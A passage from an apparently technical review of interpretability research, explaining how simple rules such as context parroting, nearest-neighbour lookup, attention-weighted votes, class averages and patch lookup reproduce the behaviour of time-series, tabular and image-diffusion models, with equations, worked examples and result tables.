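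$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially, and a system that does this while staying within bounds is chaotic. A system that settles into a steady cycle has an exponent of zero. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the best match is off by 0.001, the error reaches 1 after about seven Lyapunov times, and a match ten times closer delays this by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

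Longer inputs contain closer matches. Zhang and Gilpin show that the one-step error should fall as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the input length and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system visits. For a system with a dimension of 2.1, halving the error requires an input about 4.3 times as long. Across chaotic systems, the measured rates of improvement had a rank correlation of around 0.85 with the predicted rates.

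Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that the errors of language models on such series also fall as a power of the input length. Parroting could explain this, but the power law is only weak evidence of parroting, because the Farmer–Sidorowich method follows a similar law without copying.

### Tests on 135 chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with forecasting models on a standard collection of 135 chaotic systems, each with three to six variables. In the main comparison, every method received 512 values of one variable and had to predict the next 300, which cover ten Lyapunov times. They repeated this for every variable and for 20 random starting points per system.

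Parroting had the lowest forecast error. Its forecasts also came closest to the true distribution of states. This closeness measures whether a forecast reaches the right states, even after its timing has gone wrong. The table gives results from a related set of runs. Valid prediction time is how long a forecast stays within a fixed error limit.

| Method | Parameters | Valid prediction time (Lyapunov times) | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time |
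|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | none trained | 2.15 | 0.233 |
| Chronos | 200 million | 1.68 | 0.297 |
| TimesFM | 500 million | 1.07 | 0.440 |
| Time-MoE | 200 million | 0.92 | 0.377 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 million | 0.79 | 0.491 |

The errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for every method, so parroting did not have the lowest error every time. Adding about 10 per cent noise to the data halved parroting's valid prediction time to 1.04, which was still longer than Chronos's 0.89.

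Chronos also took about a million times as much compute to run as parroting, whatever the length of the input, not counting the compute used to train it.

The advantage was smaller on four harder tasks: a turbulent flow, heart recordings, a network of electronic circuits and a set of coupled oscillators. Parroting was the only method to rank in the top three on every task and measure, but other models sometimes beat it. On the turbulent flow, for instance, the model Moirai had an average error of 0.382 over 50 steps, compared with 0.403 for parroting.

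### How much Chronos copies

These scores show that copying is a good strategy for chaotic series, but not that any of the models uses it. The tie between networks and simple baselines in genetics likewise left open whether the networks compute an average.

Chronos's forecasts provide evidence that it copies. In one example, Chronos received 512 values from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection. Its forecast closely followed the values that had come after an earlier stretch similar to the most recent one. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Gilpin (2025), *Context parroting*, adds that Chronos forecasts more accurately when its input contains a close match. This is consistent with copying, though a close match could also help other methods.

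Long forecasts provide further evidence that Chronos copies from its input. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, measured a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02 for a Chronos forecast of the Lorenz system, whose true exponent is about 0.87. A value so close to zero means the forecast had become almost a repeating cycle, as it would if Chronos kept copying the same block.

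Copying can also look like a deeper understanding of the system. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) had Chronos forecast two Lorenz variables separately and found that the forecasts rose and fell together, as the real variables do. They took this as a sign that Chronos models one variable internally while it predicts the other. But the forecasts would show the same relationship if Chronos copied each variable's past values from the same period.

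TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt, unlike Chronos, tend to underestimate the swings of a chaotic series and soon drift towards its average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute the difference between Chronos and both TimesFM and Time-MoE to training. Chronos turns each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and learns to predict the next token, like a language model, which rewards realistic sequences. TimesFM and Time-MoE learn to minimise squared error, which is lowest for the average of the possible outcomes when the future is uncertain.

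Even Chronos does more than copy. It beats parroting on short inputs, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is partly because it can continue a local trend, which parroting cannot do. Given the series 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 and a match length of $D = 2$, parroting matches (9, 10) with (7, 8) and predicts 9, 10, 9, 10. Attention could also vary the match length between series, whereas parroting uses a fixed $D$. Parroting does better on long inputs because Chronos cannot use more than 512 values, while parroting was still improving at 65,536.

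All this evidence is behavioural. A more direct test would change the values just after the matching stretch and check whether the forecast changes in the same way. The 2026 paper does not report such a test. It compares parroting with induction heads but does not look for induction heads inside Chronos. The 2025 version claimed that forecasting models "fail to develop meaningful representations of the underlying physics", while the 2026 version says only that a model has "arguably" failed to learn the physics if it cannot beat parroting.

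### From DynaMix to two parameters

Hemmer and Durstewitz designed a model called DynaMix to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour as well as its next few values. DynaMix's forecast of the Lorenz system had an exponent of about 0.96, close to the true value of 0.87.

DynaMix has about 10,000 parameters and was trained on simulations of 34 systems. It contains ten small recurrent networks, called experts, and each computes a candidate for the next state. Attention compares the current state with every point in the context, while a filter extracts features from pairs of consecutive points. Another small network, the gate, uses the attention-weighted features and the current state to compute a weight for each expert. The next state is the weighted average of the ten candidates, and the model repeats the process from that state.

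Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified this model one part at a time:

1. **Linear experts and a linear gate.** The experts were already almost linear, since only 2 of the 30 units in each had a nonlinear response. The researchers made these units linear too, did the same for the gate, and merged the ten experts into one linear formula. Multiplying linear proposals by linear weights would normally produce squared terms, so this step changes the model and does not merely rewrite it.
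2. **No hidden dimensions.** Each expert worked with 30 numbers, although the systems have only three variables. The simplified model works directly with the three.
3. **One neighbour.** The researchers replaced attention over the whole context with a lookup of the single nearest point, $c_\tau$. They also removed some random noise and switched to Euclidean distance.
4. **The neighbour and its successor.** The filter covers two consecutive points, so once attention selects one point, the features depend only on $c_\tau$ and the point after it, $c_{\tau+1}$.

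The result is

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + B_1c_\tau + B_2c_{\tau+1} + h$$

where $z_t$ is the current state. With three variables, the matrices $A$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ and the constant $h$ contain 30 numbers. The last step uses symmetry. If someone rotates, reflects or shifts the coordinate system, the forecast should change in the same way and otherwise stay the same. Hemmer and colleagues prove that this requirement turns each matrix into a single number, removes the constant and makes the three numbers add up to 1. They call the resulting rule DynaBase:

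$$z_{t+1} = \alpha z_t + \beta c_\tau + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,c_{\tau+1}$$

One more assumption leaves a single parameter. If the current state lies exactly on a context point, the next state should be that point's successor. This requires $\beta = -\alpha$, and the rule becomes

$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau)$$

DynaBase goes to the neighbour's successor and adds $\alpha$ times the current offset from the neighbour.

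### How α changes the forecast

At $\alpha = 0$, the offset disappears and the state jumps onto the context. If each context point is a stretch of $D$ values, this is exactly Zhang and Gilpin's parroting. At $\alpha = 1$, the offset stays the same, so the state moves the same distance and direction as its neighbour did. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the offset shrinks at every step. When $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, the offset grows until a different context point becomes the nearest, and the rule then measures the offset from that point.

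Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with the context (−1, 1, −1). A state at or below zero is nearest to −1, whose successor is 1. (The final −1 has no successor, so the rule uses the first.) A state above zero is nearest to 1, whose successor is −1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a start at 0.3, the offset from 1 is −0.7, so the next state is −1 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −1.35. The first four steps for different values of $\alpha$ are:

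| α | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.35 | 0.825 | −1.088 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2.4 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

With $\alpha = 2$, a second forecast that starts at 0.31 goes through −2.38, −1.76, −0.52 and 1.96. The gap between the two forecasts doubles at each step, growing from 0.01 to 0.16 over these four steps, and after seven steps they are on opposite sides of zero. The system is chaotic because the gap grows this way even though both forecasts must stay between −3 and 3. Its Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per step.

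The context here is a two-step cycle, so the chaos comes entirely from the choice of $\alpha$. A chaotic DynaBase forecast is therefore not by itself evidence that the data are chaotic.

Parroting cannot produce chaos in this strict sense. It can only visit points in the context, and each point always leads to the same next one. Because there are finitely many points, it must eventually revisit one and then repeat the same cycle forever. Two states with the same nearest point also move to the same successor, so the gap between them cannot grow.

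Zhang and Gilpin reply that Lyapunov exponents can only be measured over finite stretches, and that a copied piece of a chaotic series has a positive exponent over such a stretch. In their forecasts of more than 316 Lyapunov times, parroting matched the distribution of states better than DynaMix did. But it was worse at reproducing the system's sensitivity to small differences, which the exponents measure. Its exponents had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for DynaMix.

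### Two ways to choose α

Hemmer and colleagues tested DynaBase on 54 chaotic systems that had also served as the test set for DynaMix. They fitted $\alpha$ separately to each system in two ways. The first was least squares on the next step. With the neighbours already found, this is a linear regression with one weight:

$$z_{t+1} - c_{\tau+1} \approx \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau)$$

Fitted this way, DynaBase gets its points from nearest neighbours and its weight from linear regression. The second way was to try values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.2, run a 10,000-step forecast with each, and keep the value whose forecast best matched the true distribution of states.

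Least squares mostly gave values below 1, which cannot produce chaos. The long forecasts gave a median of about 1.01, at which an offset from the same neighbour doubles in about 70 steps. The two versions were equally accurate over 10 steps, but the least-squares version was more accurate over 100 steps, with a scaled error of 0.71 compared with 1.06. Its long-run behaviour was worse, as the correlation between the forecasts' Lyapunov exponents and the true ones was about 0.18 with least squares and about 0.90 with the long-run target.

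The high correlation cannot come from $\alpha$ alone, because $\alpha$ was almost the same for every system. Most of the differences between systems probably come from the context, which determines what follows each neighbour and when the nearest neighbour changes. Hemmer and colleagues also estimated a single $\alpha$, 1.006, from 30 other chaotic systems and used it for all 54 without refitting. DynaBase still performed about as well as networks trained separately on each system. But one value does not suit every kind of system. For the Lorenz system in a non-chaotic, cyclic state, the best $\alpha$ was exactly 1.

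### What suffices and what DynaMix does

Two parameters, or even one fixed number, are therefore enough to forecast these systems well. However, the accuracy of DynaBase does not show whether DynaMix itself looks up a neighbour and adds a scaled offset. DynaBase's parameters were chosen to fit the true systems, not the outputs of DynaMix, and the paper compares each model's forecasts with the true systems but not with the other model's forecasts.

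Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix itself and found that it became less accurate without its attention or its filter. Replacing the gate with a linear one made little difference, which supports part of the first simplification. However, the model got worse with fewer than five experts, which is hard to reconcile with a single linear formula.

The best evidence that DynaMix looks up a nearest neighbour is its learned temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on the closest points. The size of this temperature in the published version is about 0.06. Hemmer and colleagues take this to mean that attention effectively selects one point. But at that temperature, a point 0.06 further away than the nearest still gets 37 per cent as much weight, so whether one point dominates depends on how closely packed the points in the context are.

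Hemmer and colleagues also tested the simplified versions on all 54 systems. The original DynaMix had a scaled error of 0.35 over 10 steps. Linear experts and a linear gate lowered it to 0.26, and removing the hidden dimensions lowered it to 0.23. DynaBase reached 0.13. These results show that the removed parts were unnecessary for the task, but a faithful simplification of DynaMix would have kept its errors as well as its successes. The paper does not state whether the researchers retrained the simplified versions. If they did, the versions are new models that show what can work. If they only edited the trained model, the results are better evidence of which of its parts matter.

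The two models also differ when a forecast starts far from the states in the context. Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix this way with a context from the Selkov system, a model of a chemical reaction that settles into a cycle, and its forecast correctly moved towards the cycle. DynaBase with $\alpha = 0$ jumps onto the context, and with $\alpha = 1$ it copies its neighbour's movements without getting closer to the cycle. Hemmer and colleagues got a better forecast only after refitting $\alpha$ on extra data from outside the cycle, and some mismatch remained.

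## Models for tables that vote among similar rows or compare with class averages

A tabular foundation model takes its examples from the rows of a table, whereas a forecasting model takes them from the earlier part of a series. It receives labelled rows together with new, unlabelled rows, and predicts the missing labels by in-context learning. A hospital's table, for example, might have one row per patient, with columns for age, weight and blood sugar and a label for whether the patient has diabetes. Unlike the transformers that fit regressions by gradient steps, tabular foundation models work on real tables and usually predict categories.

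*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these models on 49 classification datasets. The study gave each model 80 per cent of the rows, with their labels, and tested it on the rest. TabPFNv2 correctly labelled 85.4 per cent of the test rows, TabICLv2 86.4 per cent and Mitra 86.0 per cent. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 also gave the same label on 93 per cent of rows, which raised the question of whether they use the same method.

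All three are transformers, but they divide a table differently. TabPFNv2 (7.2 million parameters) treats every cell as a token, and its 12 layers alternate between attention across rows and across columns. Mitra (75.7 million) works similarly but gives each row's label its own token. TabICLv2 (27.6 million) first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, then adds the known labels and uses 12 layers to exchange information between rows.

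### A vote weighted by attention

Biloš and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations of each layer of TabPFNv2 (numbered 0 to 11) to find where the model determines a row's class. The probe was right 47 per cent of the time at layer 8 and 78 per cent at layer 9. Attention across rows is also most concentrated at layer 9 on all 49 datasets, so each new row draws mainly on a few labelled ones.

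This suggested a simple rule: take the attention weights in layer 9 and let the labelled rows vote.

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \alpha_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to labelled row $i$, $H$ is the number of heads (six), and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the row belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three rows with the labels "yes", "no" and "yes" have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the vote gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The rule is a kernel smoother whose weights come from the network.

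Across the 49 datasets, the probabilities from TabPFNv2's vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own, and the two gave the same label on 87 per cent of test rows. The vote also gave the same label as TabICLv2 on 86 per cent of rows, so most of the agreement in labels is not specific to TabPFNv2. It occurs because reasonably accurate methods agree on easy rows.

Biloš and colleagues obtained more specific evidence by replacing the attention weights in layer 9 with equal weights for all labelled rows. A vote with equal weights always goes to the most common class, so if the model follows the rule, it should become about as accurate as always guessing that class. On ten datasets, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Always guessing the most common class would score about 50 per cent on the full set of 49 datasets.

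Accuracy also fell sharply, to about 42 per cent, when they disabled the small networks that process each token separately in any one layer. The model therefore needs the attention in layer 9, but it also needs much else, and the intervention does not show that the vote is enough to produce the answer. Equal weights did less damage when the answers were numbers instead of categories, probably because the model's attention was already spread over more rows. The share of variance the model explained fell from 0.79 to 0.59.

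### Why the vote is not ordinary kNN

With five neighbours, kNN on TabPFNv2's final-layer activations agreed with the model on only 56 per cent of test rows, while kNN on the raw inputs agreed on 81 per cent. If the model were an ordinary nearest-neighbour program working on its own activations, kNN on those activations should have reproduced its answers.

Attention learns its own measure of similarity, so two rows can match strongly even when their activations are far apart. Biloš and colleagues tried to predict the attention weights in layer 9 from simpler measures of similarity. Distance between the raw inputs explained 22 per cent of the variation, distance between the activations in layer 8 explained 48 per cent, and a combination of four measures explained 60 per cent. The most influential rows are therefore similar to the new row in a learned way that these measures only partly capture.

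TabPFNv2 is also sensitive to the order of the columns, unlike kNN on the raw inputs. Shuffling the columns changed about 2 per cent of its predictions.

### Distance to the average of each class

A different rule fits TabICLv2. Let $z_i$ be the activations of labelled row $i$ in the final layer. The rule averages them over the $n_c$ rows of each class,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

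and gives a new row the label of the class with the nearest average. This was right on 85.4 per cent of test rows, one point below the model, and gave the same label as the model on 92 per cent.

Class averages and nearest neighbours can give different predictions. Suppose each row has only one number, class A has rows at 0, 1 and 8, and class B has rows at 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 3 and 6. A new row at 7.9 is closest to the A row at 8, but closer to B's average than to A's. If each class forms a tight cluster, such cases are rare.

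TabICLv2's activations do form such clusters, and this makes it hard to say which rule describes the model best. With five neighbours, kNN on the same activations scored 85.6 per cent and agreed with the model on about 94 per cent of rows, slightly more often than the class averages did. A logistic regression fitted to the activations scored 85.9 per cent. The logistic regression and the class averages are also close relatives. For two classes, the difference between the squared distances is

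$$\|z-\mu_0\|^2 - \|z-\mu_1\|^2 = 2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top z + \|\mu_0\|^2 - \|\mu_1\|^2$$

and the rule picks class 1 when this is positive. That is a weighted sum of the activations with a cutoff. Once the network has separated the classes so well, nearest neighbours, class averages and a linear rule all give nearly the same labels.

However, the rule does not reproduce the model's confidence. TabICLv2's predicted probabilities differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, while the probabilities computed from class averages were off by about 46.

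### How much the later layers of TabICLv2 add

The 12 layers after the labels are added hold about 26 million parameters, or 95 per cent of TabICLv2's total. Yet kNN on the activations after the first of these layers scored 82.4 per cent, only 4 points below the full model. A logistic regression trained on the activations before these layers scored 81.2 per cent. Biloš and colleagues conclude that most of the model's parameters add little accuracy, and that a lighter design could recover most of the performance.

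The 4 points from the later layers make up roughly all of TabICLv2's lead over XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost scored 82.8 per cent on the same datasets after separate tuning for each one.

The trained model also depends on these layers. Disabling any one of them lowered its score by less than 3 points, but forcing equal attention in all 12 lowered it by 29. The layers can largely compensate for one another, which suggests that the model has more of them than it needs, but only training a smaller model would show how many it could lose.

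### Swapping the rules

Biloš and colleagues applied each model's rule to the other models' activations or attention weights, because we would learn nothing about a particular network from a rule that fitted every accurate one. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Model | Own output | Attention vote | kNN, k = 5 | Class averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 61.7 |
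| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

The vote fails on TabICLv2 and the class averages fail on TabPFNv2, both scoring close to a guess of the most common class. The exact figures depend on the layer. The 47.0 per cent comes from the layer with the most concentrated attention, and choosing the best layer for each dataset raises it to 60.1 per cent, still far below the model's own accuracy.

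This is better evidence of a difference between the models than the rules' accuracy alone. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 give the same label 93 per cent of the time, but each network represents the information behind those labels differently. The contrast is weaker in Mitra, where the vote fits best but the other three rules are only 3 to 5 points behind.

### Four criteria for a faithful surrogate

Biloš and colleagues call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

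1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its labels agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

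Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two classifiers each predict "no" for 90 per cent of rows. If their predictions are unrelated, they will still agree on 82 per cent of rows, so an agreement of 91 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Correcting for chance matters here because in ten of the datasets more than 70 per cent of the rows belong to one class.

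According to the paper, the vote among similar rows met the joint standard for TabPFNv2 on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the comparison with class averages met it for TabICLv2 on 43. But the appendix shows that these counts use only the first two criteria. The evidence for the fourth criterion is also weaker than its definition requires. Preserving only the named part would mean keeping attention in layer 9 and disabling it elsewhere, but the paper's listed result for TabPFNv2 comes from the opposite test, which disabled layer 9.

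Mitra's vote narrowly missed the standard. Its correlation with the model was 0.89, but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model. Biloš and colleagues suggest that attention across columns mixes in information that the vote leaves out. TabPFNv2's vote was 5.0 points less accurate than its model on average. The paper treats this vote as faithful mainly on tables with few classes, where the gap was about 2 points.

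The vote's average correlation with TabPFNv2 fell from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten, and was between 0.71 and 0.76 on some tables of handwritten digits. The simple methods also clearly failed to match the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers. A linear rule on that model's final activations did worse than always predicting the average. The predictions of kNN had a correlation of up to 0.87 with the model's, but explained only about 57 per cent of the variance in the true answers, compared with 80 per cent for the model.

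Biloš and colleagues write that their rules are simple descriptions of input–output behaviour, "not claims about internal computation". The paper's abstract is less cautious, describing each rule as confirmed by causal intervention. The evidence for TabPFNv2 supports a claim between these two, since it identifies a layer that the predictions depend on but not the full calculation.

### Failures that the rules predict

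A good surrogate should also predict where the network goes wrong. Biloš and colleagues tested this by altering the data in eight ways, two of them aimed at the proposed rules. One flips the labels of the most central 15 per cent of rows, which are close neighbours of many others and so should have a lot of influence on a vote. The other replaces each value in a column with its rank, so that incomes of 20,000, 21,000 and 90,000 become 1, 2 and 3. This keeps the order but removes the distances that class averages depend on.

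For comparison, they fitted XGBoost and a small neural network from scratch on the same altered data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost on 24 datasets. The cube-root change compresses large values but keeps their order.

| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels of central rows | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
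| Replace values with ranks | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Take cube roots | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

Both targeted changes hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than the small network, and Biloš and colleagues take this as confirmation of the rules. But XGBoost, which neither votes among similar rows nor compares class averages, was hurt more than either model by the flipped labels and nearly as much as TabPFNv2 by the ranks.

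The result for ranks is especially hard to interpret. A decision tree uses only the order of the values, so taking cube roots did not affect XGBoost. Replacing values with ranks did, so it must have changed something besides the distances, perhaps through its treatment of tied values. Mitra's performance barely fell with ranks, although the rule that fits it best is the same kind of vote as TabPFNv2's. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to Mitra's preprocessing, which already converts values into something like ranks.

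The changes also do not distinguish the two rules, since each change hurt both models. A sharper test would flip only the labels of the few rows that get the most attention for a query. Under the vote rule, the model's answer should flip too, while under a rule based on class averages it should barely change if the classes are large.

### Looking for a regression inside TabPFNv2

A model that learned linear regression would have to work out coefficients from the labelled rows. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for these coefficients in TabPFNv2. They made tables in which the answer was $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, with different $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each table, and trained probes to read the two coefficients from the activations.

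The probes failed when each table went through the model separately. They succeeded, from about layer 6, when Gupta and colleagues combined all the tables into one and added a column that showed which coefficients applied to each row. But the researchers acknowledge that these probes probably detected which group a row came from and output the coefficients for that group. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that TabPFNv2 represents slopes in a general form.

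Gupta and colleagues also tested the formula $z = a \cdot b + c$. They could read the product $a \cdot b$ with probes in the middle layers but less well in the last one, and they see this as a sign that the model multiplies first and then adds. But the product equals $z - c$, and by layer 5 linear probes could read both $z$ and $c$ from the activations. A linear probe could therefore get the product by subtracting $c$ from $z$, even if the network never used the product as an intermediate step. Changing the product inside the network and checking whether the answer changes with it would help to show whether the network uses it.

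### A table model with a kernel smoother built in

Researchers can also build a simple rule into a model instead of searching for one in a finished model. Miftachov and colleagues did this with KernelICL, which replaces the final output network of the original version of TabICL with a kernel smoother. This makes the weight of each labelled row in a prediction explicit.

TabICL processes labelled and unlabelled rows differently, so two identical rows can end up with different activations. To make distances between rows meaningful, KernelICL sends the labelled rows through the network a second time as if they had no labels, and compares the new row with these copies. The researchers then trained the whole model further on artificial tables.

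On 55 datasets with two classes, KernelICL's accuracy was 82.87 per cent with a Gaussian kernel and 82.79 per cent with kNN. A version with an ordinary output network and the same extra training scored 82.91 per cent, so a kernel smoother is sufficient as the last step of such a model. This does not show that the original TabICL was already computing a kernel smoother, because the model was trained further with the new output step.

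The weights are exact, but there may be too many for a person to check. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely the weight is spread with perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i)$, which equals 5 when five rows share the weight equally. Average perplexity was about 29 per cent of the number of labelled rows for the Gaussian version and about 12 per cent for the kNN version. With 1,000 labelled rows, a prediction would be like an average of 290 rows for the Gaussian version and 120 for the kNN version. Using only five neighbours made the predictions easy to inspect but lowered accuracy to 81.28 per cent.

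Even with five neighbours, most of the complexity remains in the network that determines which rows are close. On a diabetes dataset with 154 test patients, KernelICL was right for 75.3 per cent and kNN on the raw measurements for 68.8 per cent. The difference was ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours were more alike than kNN's in blood sugar and body mass index, the main known risk factors, and less alike in skin thickness and insulin. A doctor could look up the five past patients behind a prediction, but the list would not explain how the network placed them near the new one.

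## Image generators that act as patch lookup or as linear filters

A table model has its labelled rows available when it makes a prediction, whereas an image generator has only the weights it learned in training. Researchers can still predict individual output images from some small generators using simple rules. One rule looks up similar patches of the training images, and another is a linear regression on the pixels.

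### How a diffusion model makes an image

These generators are diffusion models, the type of model behind many image and video tools. At the core of each is a network that removes noise. During training, a program takes an image $x$, adds random noise to every pixel and gives the network the result,

$$z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The network outputs an estimate $D(z,\sigma)$ of the clean image, and training minimises the average squared error $\|D(z,\sigma) - x\|^2$.

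To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise at a high $\sigma$. The network's first estimate is only a blur, so the program moves the noisy image part of the way towards it, to a slightly lower noise level $\sigma'$:

$$z' = D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(z - D)$$

It then runs the network on $z'$ and repeats until the noise is gone. This version adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the final image. Researchers can therefore give a network and a simple rule the same starting noise and compare the two images pixel by pixel.

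### The ideal denoiser only reproduces its training images

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $z$, weighted by their probability. Suppose there are $N$ training images, all equally likely. The probability that noise turned image $x_i$ into $z$ falls with the distance between them, so Bayes' rule gives

$$D^*(z,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

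This is a Gaussian kernel smoother with the noise level as its bandwidth and the training images as its stored answers.

A generator that followed this rule exactly could only reproduce its training images. Once the noisy image is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that training image gets more weight, so the next step moves the noisy image even closer to it. By the end, the bandwidth is so narrow that the nearest training image has all the weight.

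A network that did perfectly on its training task would therefore never create anything new. Trained networks do create new images, so they must fall short of the ideal denoiser, and they do so in similar ways. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) notes that networks with different designs often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. This can happen even when the networks were trained on parts of a dataset that have no images in common. This consistency suggests that the networks may follow a common rule.

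### Looking up patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived a rule from two constraints on convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance, which means that the network applies the same computation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

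They then worked out the best estimate possible under both limits. It is still a similarity-weighted average, but each pixel now has its own weights, based only on its patch. Because the network cannot tell where in the image a patch is, the average includes training patches from every position. For the estimate at pixel $p$, the rule is

$$D(z,\sigma)_p = \sum_{\varphi} w_\varphi\,\varphi_0, \qquad w_\varphi \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_{\Omega_p}-\varphi\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

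Here $z_{\Omega_p}$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $\varphi$ runs over all training patches of the same size, and $\varphi_0$ is the central pixel of $\varphi$. (Kamb and Ganguli also shrink the images as they add noise, which doesn't change the idea.)

Neighbouring pixels have overlapping patches, so they tend to match the same part of a training image. Distant pixels can match different images, and the result is a mosaic of training patches. This requires locality, because with equivariance alone the rule could only produce shifted copies of whole training images.

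Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the rule with a training set of one all-black and one all-white image and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. In a finished image, every pixel must have the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the central pixel's colour, but stripes one pixel wide do not. Although the training set contains only two images, the number of possible finished images grows exponentially with image size.

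### How well patch lookup predicts trained networks

The theory does not specify the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli estimated it from the trained networks. At each noise level, they chose the size that made the rule's output best match the network's on a separate set of images. The patches shrank as the noise fell, ending at 3 by 3 pixels.

They tested two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA). The ResNet has eight layers, and each output pixel can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels. In the UNet, an output pixel can depend on the whole image. The table shows the median $r^2$ over 100 generated images, where 1 is a perfect match between the rule's image and the network's.

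| Dataset | ResNet, patch lookup | ResNet, ideal denoiser | UNet, patch lookup | UNet, ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most impressive. On FashionMNIST, where many images look alike, even the ideal denoiser scores up to 0.80. For the UNet on faces, a version of the rule that compares only patches from the same position scores higher, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places across this dataset, and the UNet can determine a pixel's position from the edges of the image.

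The rule also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes draw trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the rule often makes the same mistake when given the same starting noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image develops without information about how many legs the image already has. These shared errors are good evidence of behavioural equivalence, as shared errors were for the single attention layer and gradient descent.

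But the network cannot be comparing each patch with every training patch, as the rule requires. The six middle layers of the ResNet contain about 3.5 million weights, while CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 154 million pixel values. The network must get similar results in a more compact way, and Kamb and Ganguli derived their rule without examining the network's internal steps.

The match is weaker for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image. For a UNet with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object with a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from the ResNet, so poor calibration may explain part of the drop, but no patch size would give the rule a mechanism for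 making an object coherent.

### Regression from noisy pixels to clean ones

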